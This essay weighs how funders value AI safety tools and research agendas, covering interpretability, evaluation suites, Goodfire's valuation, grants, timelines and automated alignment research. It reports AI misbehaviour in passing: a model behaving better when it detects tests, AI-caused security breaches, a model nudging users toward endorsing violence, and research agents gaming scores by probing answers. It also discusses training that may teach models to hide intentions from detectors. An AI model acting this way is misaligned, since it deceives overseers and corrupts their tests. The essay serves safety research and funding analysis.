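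Even with these findings, dictionaries may be useful for separating concepts in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there, though little in the neurons. But Korznikov and colleagues trained their dictionaries for real models on the residual stream, so this argument is more a reason to look for better dictionaries than to trust the current ones.

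For practical safety work, neurons have some of the same weaknesses as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though they did better than keyword searches. So a researcher who already knows what to look for should probably still start with a simple probe. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models.

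### Which tools remain useful

The two criticisms have different consequences for interpretability. If sparse autoencoders fail because models contain nothing that people can read, most of the agenda fails too. If researchers can read the neurons directly, the agenda is stronger than before, and only the tools that depend on dictionaries lose much of their value.

| Tool | What has to be true for it to stay useful |
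|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Its dictionaries reveal things that simpler methods miss |
| SAELens | Researchers still want to train and study such dictionaries |
| Neuronpedia | Researchers need to look up and compare parts of a model, whatever those parts are |
| TransformerLens | Reading or changing a model's activations is useful |
| Inspect | A model's behavior in tests is informative |

TransformerLens is free software that Nanda created before sparse autoencoders became popular. It lets researchers load an open language model, record its activations and change them while the model runs. Researchers can use it to train a linear probe, steer a model or study a neuron, all without a sparse autoencoder. Another library could replace TransformerLens, or it could fail to keep up with new models, but poor results from sparse autoencoders don't by themselves reduce the need for it.

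Neuronpedia is somewhere in between. It began in 2023 as a game in which people tried to explain individual neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders when researchers did. Its pages can go back to displaying neurons with little change to the basic idea. It has also published work on tracing circuits (the chains of steps a model uses to reach an answer) by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups.

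The circuit work only partly reduces Neuronpedia's dependence on sparse autoencoders, because much of this tracing uses transcoders, which are closely related. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field either. Researchers can also trace circuits through neurons, and inneratom-ai notes that the nonprofit Transluce did so in 2025. Neuronpedia's future therefore depends partly on how easily it can support tracing through neurons.

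Gemma Scope and SAELens are the most exposed, but both still have uses. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, for its newer Gemma 3 models, in December 2025, the same month as Nanda's talk. Smith and colleagues had also used the original Gemma Scope's autoencoders in tests that helped show the technique's limits. The people who build such tools can also move to other work. Curt Tigges helped develop SAELens and later led Goodfire's technical study of neurons.

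A funder who supported Gemma Scope, SAELens and Neuronpedia's dictionary pages in 2024 would have had three grants that depended largely on one technique, sparse autoencoders. Adding TransformerLens would have spread the risk further, but all four projects would still have depended on researchers learning something useful by studying a model's internals. Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, doesn't depend on that, but many of those evaluations would become misleading together if models behaved better whenever they noticed a test.

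That happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda recounts that Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behavior because the model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so Anthropic could run them again. The method needed the model's activations but no dictionary, so it would have worked just as well without sparse autoencoders.

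## How safety tools and agendas are valued

A funder comparing Inspect with ARC's theory can't look up what investors would pay for either. Nobody sells shares in ARC, and most people who would benefit from safer AI pay nothing toward the research. So the funder has to estimate directly how much good the work does. The formulas for this look a little like rNPV, but they need numbers nobody has measured.

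### The value of an agenda

The value of a research agenda is the chance that it succeeds, times the benefit if it does, times the share of that benefit that would not have come about otherwise:

*value of an agenda = p × B × s*

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance (*p*) of producing a method that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points (*B*). Other researchers would probably have achieved half of that cut anyway, so the counterfactual share (*s*) is 50%. The agenda's expected reduction in risk is *p* × *B* × *s*, or 0.25 percentage points. A funder can divide this by the agenda's cost to compare it with other agendas.

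A company valuing a drug does not need *s*. If its drug closely resembles a rival's, patients gain little from having both, but the company still earns money from every sale. A charity that ignored *s* could spend its whole budget on work that other people were about to do.

Nobody can observe any of the three numbers. For *p*, no agreed event marks an agenda as a success, and even a clear failure can be hard to interpret, as MIRI's was.

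The benefit, *B*, depends on how dangerous AI would be without the new method, whether AI companies would use it, and what other agendas achieve. If two agendas would each produce a reliable lie detector for AI models, then once one succeeds, the other is worth much less, so a funder can't just add their values.

The counterfactual share depends on what would have happened without the work. Sometimes another group publishes the same result a year later, which suggests that the first group brought it forward by about a year. That year could matter enormously if very capable AI arrives during it, but hardly at all if such AI is still a decade away.

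Modest disagreements about each number multiply into a very large one. These estimates are invented:

| | Cautious funder | Hopeful funder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 3% | 10% |
| Cut in risk if it succeeds | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Counterfactual share | 20% | 60% |
| Value of the agenda | 0.012 percentage points | 0.36 percentage points |

The two funders' estimates differ by a factor of about three on each line and by a factor of 30 in the result. In the earlier rNPV example, the buyer and seller used different success rates and reached values that differed by a factor of seven, but they could at least check those rates against thousands of past drug programs.

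The formula can still make an argument more precise. Christiano thinks ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. If the whole benefit came from reaching those goals, doing so would have to cut the risk by about four percentage points beyond what other people's work would achieve. The figure would be lower if partial successes also helped. A donor who doubts ARC can ask whether four points is believable, which is easier to argue about than whether the agenda is "promising".

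### The value of a tool

A tool reduces risk mainly through the research that people do with it. Its value is the progress it adds to each agenda, times what that progress is worth, summed over all the agendas that use it. The funder then subtracts the cost of upkeep and any harm from helping to make AI more capable:

*value of a tool = Σ (gᵢ × vᵢ) − M − H*

Here *vᵢ* is the value of a year's progress on agenda *i*, *gᵢ* is the extra progress the tool makes possible, *M* is the upkeep and *H* is the harm. Each *vᵢ* comes from the agenda formula, converted into money so the funder can compare it with the cost.

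Suppose three agendas use a tool that costs £360,000 a year to maintain and does no harm.

| Agenda | Value of a year's progress | Extra progress from the tool | Tool's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4 million | 5% | £200,000 |
| B | £1 million | 20% | £200,000 |
| C (a dead end) | £0 | 40% | £0 |
| Total | | | £400,000 |

The tool is worth £40,000 more than it costs. If a year's progress on A is worth only £2 million, the tool's total value falls to £300,000, which is £60,000 less than it costs. The researchers on C benefit most from the tool and would probably praise it most, but their benefit adds nothing to its value.

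Someone who funds the tool has therefore taken a view on A, B and C, perhaps without noticing. Funding a tool still involves judging research agendas, but it reduces the loss from misjudging one of them. If five equally valuable agendas each gain the same amount from a tool and one turns out to be a dead end, the tool loses a fifth of its value, whereas a grant made directly to that agenda would lose all of its value. This protection is much weaker if all five depend on the same technique, as Gemma Scope's users did.

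### When a maintenance team pays for itself

A simpler test is to count only the staff time a tool saves. A full team for Inspect Evals would have cost about £360,000 a year in 2025. If a month of a researcher's time costs £10,000, the team pays for itself by saving 36 researcher-months a year. Each user would have to save about 16 working days a year if there were 50 regular users, or about four days if there were 200.

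Savings of that size are plausible. Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI gave Arcadia Impact detailed feedback in September 2025. Users described problems including tests that crashed, tests that failed to detect when a model was cheating, and settings they could change only by editing the source code. Someone who loses two days to each of two such problems loses four days. But Arcadia's funding proposal doesn't estimate the total hours lost to these problems, so the case for the team relies on testimony.

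The calculation also leaves out benefits other than saved time. Sid Black, a researcher at UK AISI, said the collection let his team test models on a much wider range of evaluations and make stronger, more general claims. Another staff member said that users' bug reports had helped guide Inspect's own development, so people who never ran a test from the collection also benefited.

Other omissions make the team look better than it is. Without the team, the existing code would still be online and a large organization could repair the few tests it needed, so users would not have to start from nothing. Only the time the team saves beyond that should count. The £360,000 also leaves out volunteers' hours, and a mistake in a shared test can waste the time of everyone who relies on it.

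The largest omission is what researchers do with the months they save. Valuing a month at £10,000 assumes that the research is worth what it costs. The team would pass the test even if all 36 months went to agenda C, which would make no one safer. £360,000 would be far too low a value if one of those months led to a reliable way of catching a deceptive model.

### Help for AI developers

The last term in the formula, *H*, matters because safety tools are often useful for building better AI products. Arcadia lists "elicitation" among the uses of Inspect Evals, meaning trying to get the best possible performance out of a model, for instance by improving the software that lets it act as an agent. Safety testers need to do this because a model that looks harmless with poor software may be dangerous with good software. The license also allows a company that sells AI agents to run the same tests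 to improve its product.

As an invented example, a tool might make AI development as a whole 0.01% faster and safety research 1% faster. Each year's general progress would then arrive less than an hour sooner, and each year's safety research more than three days sooner. The tool looks worthwhile unless an hour of general progress does more harm than three days of safety research does good. Large AI companies also tend to have their own testing software, so a free tool probably adds less to their work than to a small nonprofit's.

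Interpretability is harder to judge because the same result can improve both safety and commercial value. Goodfire's funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes using interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, the false statements it presents as fact. A model that hallucinates less is more trustworthy and easier to sell. A charity worried about the speed of AI development might count the added commercial appeal as a drawback, while a company would count it as a source of revenue.

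### Measures that funders can see

Nobody can observe the terms in the formulas, so funders use proxies such as the number of users, which favors tools. Inspect scores far higher on this measure than ARC's algorithms for random networks. But the measure gives users working on a dead end the same weight as everyone else.

Citations tend to favor agendas that are already popular, because each new paper in a busy field cites many of the others. Sparse autoencoders would have looked excellent by this measure while many groups were working on them, whatever their practical value. Citations can also understate the value of tools, since researchers may use software every day without citing it. Benchmarks are an exception, because people usually name the test when they report a score.

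Adoption by AI developers is better evidence, since it can show that the work changed a real system. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives an example from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse it when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

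Even here the counterfactual share is uncertain, because Google may have been the company most likely to find the problem by itself. According to the same report, it is the only major developer whose published safety framework treats manipulation as a capability to track. Adoption also favors work on current models that a company can use straight away, which again counts against ARC.

Expert judgment is the only way to give an agenda much credit before it has results. It is most reliable when experts form their opinions independently, which they often don't. When Nanda helped fund Inspect Evals, he was judging work outside his own field, and he cited other people's endorsements and the organizations already using the collection. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, cited good things he had heard about Inspect and the enthusiasm of other donors. Both may well have been right,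 but their approval is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Arcadia had also asked users for supporting statements, and people who found the collection useless had little reason to send one.

### How funders say they choose

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explains each of the five grants it made in the first half of 2026 to address the risks of advanced AI. They totaled about $1.16 million. Several depended on a deadline of August 2, when the European Union's AI Office was due to gain the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models.

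| Recipient | Amount | What the grant pays for | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office | The Office can't enforce the rules without them |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month team working on the same problem | The Office needs measurements before the deadline |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of evaluation results | People can't compare scores from different sources |
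| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications in support of UK AI safety institutions | Defending them costs less than rebuilding them |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organizations | No single organization can sustain it alone |

Founders Pledge's grant to the EvalEval coalition is the clearest example of funding for a shared tool. Researchers often leave out the settings they used, so the coalition wrote a common format for reporting results. CAISI had already adopted the format when Founders Pledge made the grant.

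These reasons are mostly about the counterfactual share. Founders Pledge looked for work that wouldn't exist without its money and that someone was waiting to use. It describes the benefits in words and doesn't estimate the chance of success for any of the five grants. This is a sensible way to spend about a million dollars quickly, but it would rarely lead to a grant for a theory that needs ten years and has no user yet. None of the five grants went to a research agenda of that kind.

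Coefficient Giving decided on its grant to Resolution in only six weeks, and nobody can yet measure the results of Resolution's agendas, so the decision must have depended heavily on the funder's opinion of the researchers. The donors to Inspect Evals asked mainly whether the work was neglected and whether serious organizations used it. Donors can answer both questions with evidence when they fund a tool, but when they fund an agenda, they usually can't judge whether serious organizations use it until late in the work.

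### Goodfire's price

A few safety organizations have a market price, and Goodfire's has risen the most visibly. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath started the company in June 2024. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Ho had argued six months earlier that for-profit companies could grow much faster than nonprofits and bring a different pool of money into AI safety.

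Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing our $50M Series A*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total funding to $209 million, according to Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. If the valuation includes the new cash, as is usual, the February investors bought about 12% of the company. Timaeus, by comparison, had about $2.5 million for 2025.

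Sales of Goodfire's first product can't explain that price. Ember, launched in December 2024, used sparse autoencoders to let customers find and adjust concepts inside open language models. Contrary Research reports that the larger model cost $1.90 per million tokens (pieces of text), with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per customer. A customer running Ember nonstop at that limit would have paid about $50,000 a year, so Goodfire would have needed 2,000 such customers to take in $100 million a year.

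By 2026 Goodfire was selling something closer to a research service. It describes a platform that its staff use with a few selected customers to study models, change their behavior and monitor them. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and it says it found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's by studying a biological AI model. It also has Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The funding announcement gives no revenue figure.

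Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, one of the firms that invested in Goodfire in February, explain the investment by calling its platform a "control layer" for AI, pointing to its work in medicine and finance, and stressing how many leading interpretability researchers it has hired. The researchers may be the most durable part of Goodfire's value, because sparse autoencoders had already disappointed by the time DFJ Growth invested, and Goodfire's Cammarata has since turned back to neurons. Goodfire's investors seem to have paid for techniques that its staff had yet to invent, much as investors in a drug platform pay for drugs that nobody has designed yet.

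### The talks with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. An acquisition price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

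The best available account of why Goodfire was not sold to OpenAI is second-hand. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That could mean that the founders expected a higher price later, or that they thought an independent company would do more good. These two motives have very different implications for safety.

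On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to study what happens within the models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment." The findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers make the models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

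Apollo's role is closer to an inspection. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the people overseeing them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

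Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair for a project whose main audience is the client. The work may still do a great deal for safety, because OpenAI's researchers can change a model during training, which an outside inspector can't do. But it doesn't provide the kind of independent check that Apollo's reports might.

### Whether the price tracks safety

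Goodfire's price probably reflects expected revenue, the scarcity of good interpretability researchers, and the company's usefulness to a particular buyer. Nobody outside the deals can tell how much each contributed. Usefulness to the buyer probably mattered most in the talks, since OpenAI had just had breaches that it couldn't explain. The figure above $5 billion that one buyer explored is weaker evidence of the company's value than the $1.25 billion valuation at which investors bought shares.

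Each part of the price is only loosely related to safety. Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease could earn a lot of money and save lives without making AI any less likely to escape control. If a method for detecting deception prevented a disaster, nearly everyone would benefit, but only Goodfire's customers would have paid for it. Exclusive control can raise the price while reducing the safety value. A buyer might pay extra to keep Goodfire's methods from its rivals, although the public would be safer if every developer had them. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports that Ho's own case for interpretability includes the benefits of independent research across different AI companies.

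Some safety researchers worry that Goodfire's most profitable work could also damage the tools. Suppose a company detects signs of bad intentions inside a model and trains the model until the signs disappear. The intentions may be gone, or the model may have learned to represent them in a way that the detector misses. This kind of training is often called *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the concern but points out that Goodfire breaks each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, instead of penalizing whatever a detector finds. The post leaves open whether that difference is enough to avoid the problem.

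*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the work as normal safety research that several other groups have done. Its author doesn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and argues that somebody has to do the research to find out. One commenter replied that the real issue is selling the methods to leading AI companies, because interpretability should remain a "held-out test set for alignment", a check that developers haven't trained their models to pass. The author answered that such a plan would be surprising.

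Both sides have a point, because research on small models can show whether the danger is real before anyone takes the risk with a large one. The work at OpenAI makes the question more pressing. Monitoring a training run differs from training a model to satisfy the monitor, but researchers may gradually produce a similar result if they keep adjusting the training until Goodfire's tools stop finding problems. OpenAI could be very satisfied with the tools, and Goodfire's price could rise, while the tools became less reliable as a test.

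The price is more informative about the counterfactual share, which is how much a grant would add. Investors have already put $209 million into Goodfire, so a charity that funded the same research would probably add little. Investors are unlikely to put money into ARC's theorems or the upkeep of Inspect Evals, so a grant there is more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, though the funder still has to decide whether that work is worth doing.

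## How short timelines and AI-written code change the choice

The formula for a tool's value covers one year of use. But building a new tool takes time or money before anyone benefits, so its value also depends on how many years people will use it. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, which could leave very few years of use. AI has also made software much cheaper to write, so a tool may need less use to be worth building.

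### Payback time

Suppose a research team stops work for a year to build a tool that then raises its output by 20%. The team loses a year of research and gains back a fifth of a year in every year of use, so it breaks even after five years of use, or six years from the start. If the tool takes *b* years to build and raises output by a fraction *g*, then

*years of use needed = b ÷ g*

The table adds the build time, to show how long the team waits from the start of the project.

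| Build time | 10% gain | 20% gain | 50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 3 months | 2 years 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Sharing the tool also shortens the time it takes to make up for the year spent building it. If ten teams of the same size each gain 20%, together they gain two team-years every year, so they make up for the builders' lost year after six months of use. This assumes all ten switch at once, but Apollo spent three months trying Inspect before it switched.

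Suppose the one-year tool serves only the team that built it. If research stops mattering after two years, the team does 1.2 years' worth of research instead of two. If research matters for ten years, the team does 10.8 years' worth instead of ten. A team that thinks the two cases equally likely would break even on average, but it should probably not build the tool, because a year of research is likely to matter more when there are only two years in which to do it.

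Drug platforms take even longer. Compound estimates about 14 years to a first approval, but founders can safely assume that there will still be patients to treat by then.

Spending on maintaining a tool, unlike spending on building one, brings its benefits in the same year. If maintaining Inspect Evals is worth the cost in 2027, it is worth it even if timelines are short. Short timelines are therefore a reason to avoid building large new tools, but only a weak reason to neglect existing ones.

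### How many years there might be

Much of the recent change in forecasts comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The pace estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

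Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's own model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's figure.

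Other forecasts are later. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up research but doubts that it explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its own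 researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the result excludes any gains from GPT-5.2 itself.

Tadepalli's other main argument is that AI that can automate AI research might still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields. METR's report has no evidence about that. The earlier step, automating AI research, matters more to a funder of safety tools because that is when automated researchers could replace the people who use the tools.

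The record of past forecasts is a reason to take the early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies underestimated it. But forecasts also change a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

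A funder can't safely plan around either date, and Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. A tool that takes three months to build and raises ten teams' output by 20% would pass that test, since it breaks even four and a half months after the start, but the one-year tool for a single team would not.

Short timelines are also a problem for long research agendas, because a theory that needs ten years may produce nothing useful in two. According to Mowshowitz, ARC's Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Christiano thought ARC might need about that long just to find out that its agenda had failed. A pause would give both tools and theories more time. Without one, short timelines favor whichever tools or agendas can produce results soon.

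### When software is cheap to write

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. OpenAI told Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. It also reports that its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It expects research as a whole to speed up less than these figures might suggest, because coding is only one of the things that can slow it down.

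Even so, faster coding can help a tool break even much sooner. If agents cut the building time of the 20% tool from a year to a month, it breaks even in six months instead of six years. Waiting can also make sense. Suppose a tool would take a year to build today, but agents available in six months could help a team build it in three months. A team that waited could do six months of research, then build the tool and have it three months before a team that started today.

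AI-written code weakens one reason for sharing tools, which is to avoid writing the same software many times. Suppose a team already uses a shared tool that raises its output by 15%, and software written for its own needs would raise output by 20%. If writing the software takes a month, the team needs two years to make up for the lost work. If AI cuts the writing time to a week, the team needs six months. Apollo adopted Inspect partly to avoid spending months building features itself, and might choose differently if its own agents could add them in a few days.

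Other reasons for sharing tools become stronger. If every team writes its own version of a hacking test, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the software. People outside a company are also less likely to trust a result from its private tool, which is partly why Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs. An agent can write a new test in an afternoon, but CAISI, UK AISI and several competing companies may still not agree to use it.

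AI agents can do some of the upkeep on shared tools, such as repairing a test that crashes after a software update. They are less help when an update lowers a score by four percentage points without causing an error, unless somebody has decided what the right score is. Someone also has to review the agents' code, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals were already short of time for that.

AI agents make it easier for a second team to check an important test by rewriting it from its published description and seeing whether the scores match. The two teams would do better to use different AI models to write the code, because the same model may make the same mistakes in both versions.

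So funders have less reason to pay for software whose only benefit is convenience, and more reason to pay people to agree on tests, check them and maintain the results. This work also takes time to repay its cost, especially when institutions must agree.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

If agents can write the tools, they may also be able to do some of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that resembles humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the imperfect answers of a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers.

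Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then shared findings and code as they worked on the same task, and reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent methods and test them for much longer, but the gap is very large.

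The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it improved results by half a point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and falling for jailbreaks. For each behavior, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. They worked for up to 48 hours, and each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The evaluator rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

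The best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception. Across behaviors, the figure ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task measures success. The gains carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with Petri, the treated models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

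Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This shows that trying many ideas has become cheap, but not that agents have better ideas, because the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run with five agents costs less than $1,000 in model fees, excluding the chips and the work of preparing the tests. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

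This system could reasonably be called a platform. When Chen and colleagues moved from deception to privacy violations, they changed the tests and the target model but kept the agents, the shared forum and the checks for cheating. This is a little like Moderna changing the instructions in its mRNA while keeping the chemistry. The system may also improve whenever a better model comes out, without anyone rebuilding the rest. But each new problem still needs its own reliable test, as each new vaccine needs its own trial.

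Automated research could also make different projects more alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the basic approach that was dominant in the literature. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different broad direction prevented this convergence and produced better results, but Chen and colleagues saw no gain from similar guidance. A hundred copies of one model reading the same papers are unlikely to protect against correlated failure as well as a hundred independent researchers would.

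### Problems without a reliable score

Both experiments used problems that a computer can score. Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument Chen and colleagues summarize, warn that automated research can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because they can miss mistakes. Much of alignment research depends on this kind of judgment. For example, if an agent proposes a way to get a superhuman model to report what it is hiding, nobody has a known answer to check the model's reports against.

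Agents exploited weaknesses even when there was a score. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were right. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They mostly cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

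Such a research platform would therefore help some agendas much more than others. ARC could have agents improve its estimators for random networks, since it can score the estimators against sampling. Agents might also prove theorems that ARC has already stated precisely. They would have more trouble deciding whether a new definition of "explanation" would help catch a deceptive model. Work on behavior that is extremely rare, or that appears only in future models, is also hard to automate, because the agents have no test to improve against.

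Wen and colleagues see automating well-specified problems as a way to give researchers more time for this vaguer, less certain work. They also hope that a general method for supervising stronger models would let agents work on problems that nobody can score directly. The disappointing result with Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is not yet available.

In the meantime, they expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck, which would make shared tests more valuable but also make them useful for less time. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri to score the results. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because Sonnet was trying to improve the Petri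 score, that score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. If agents can try dozens of training methods against a test in a weekend, somebody has to keep producing tests that the agents haven't seen.
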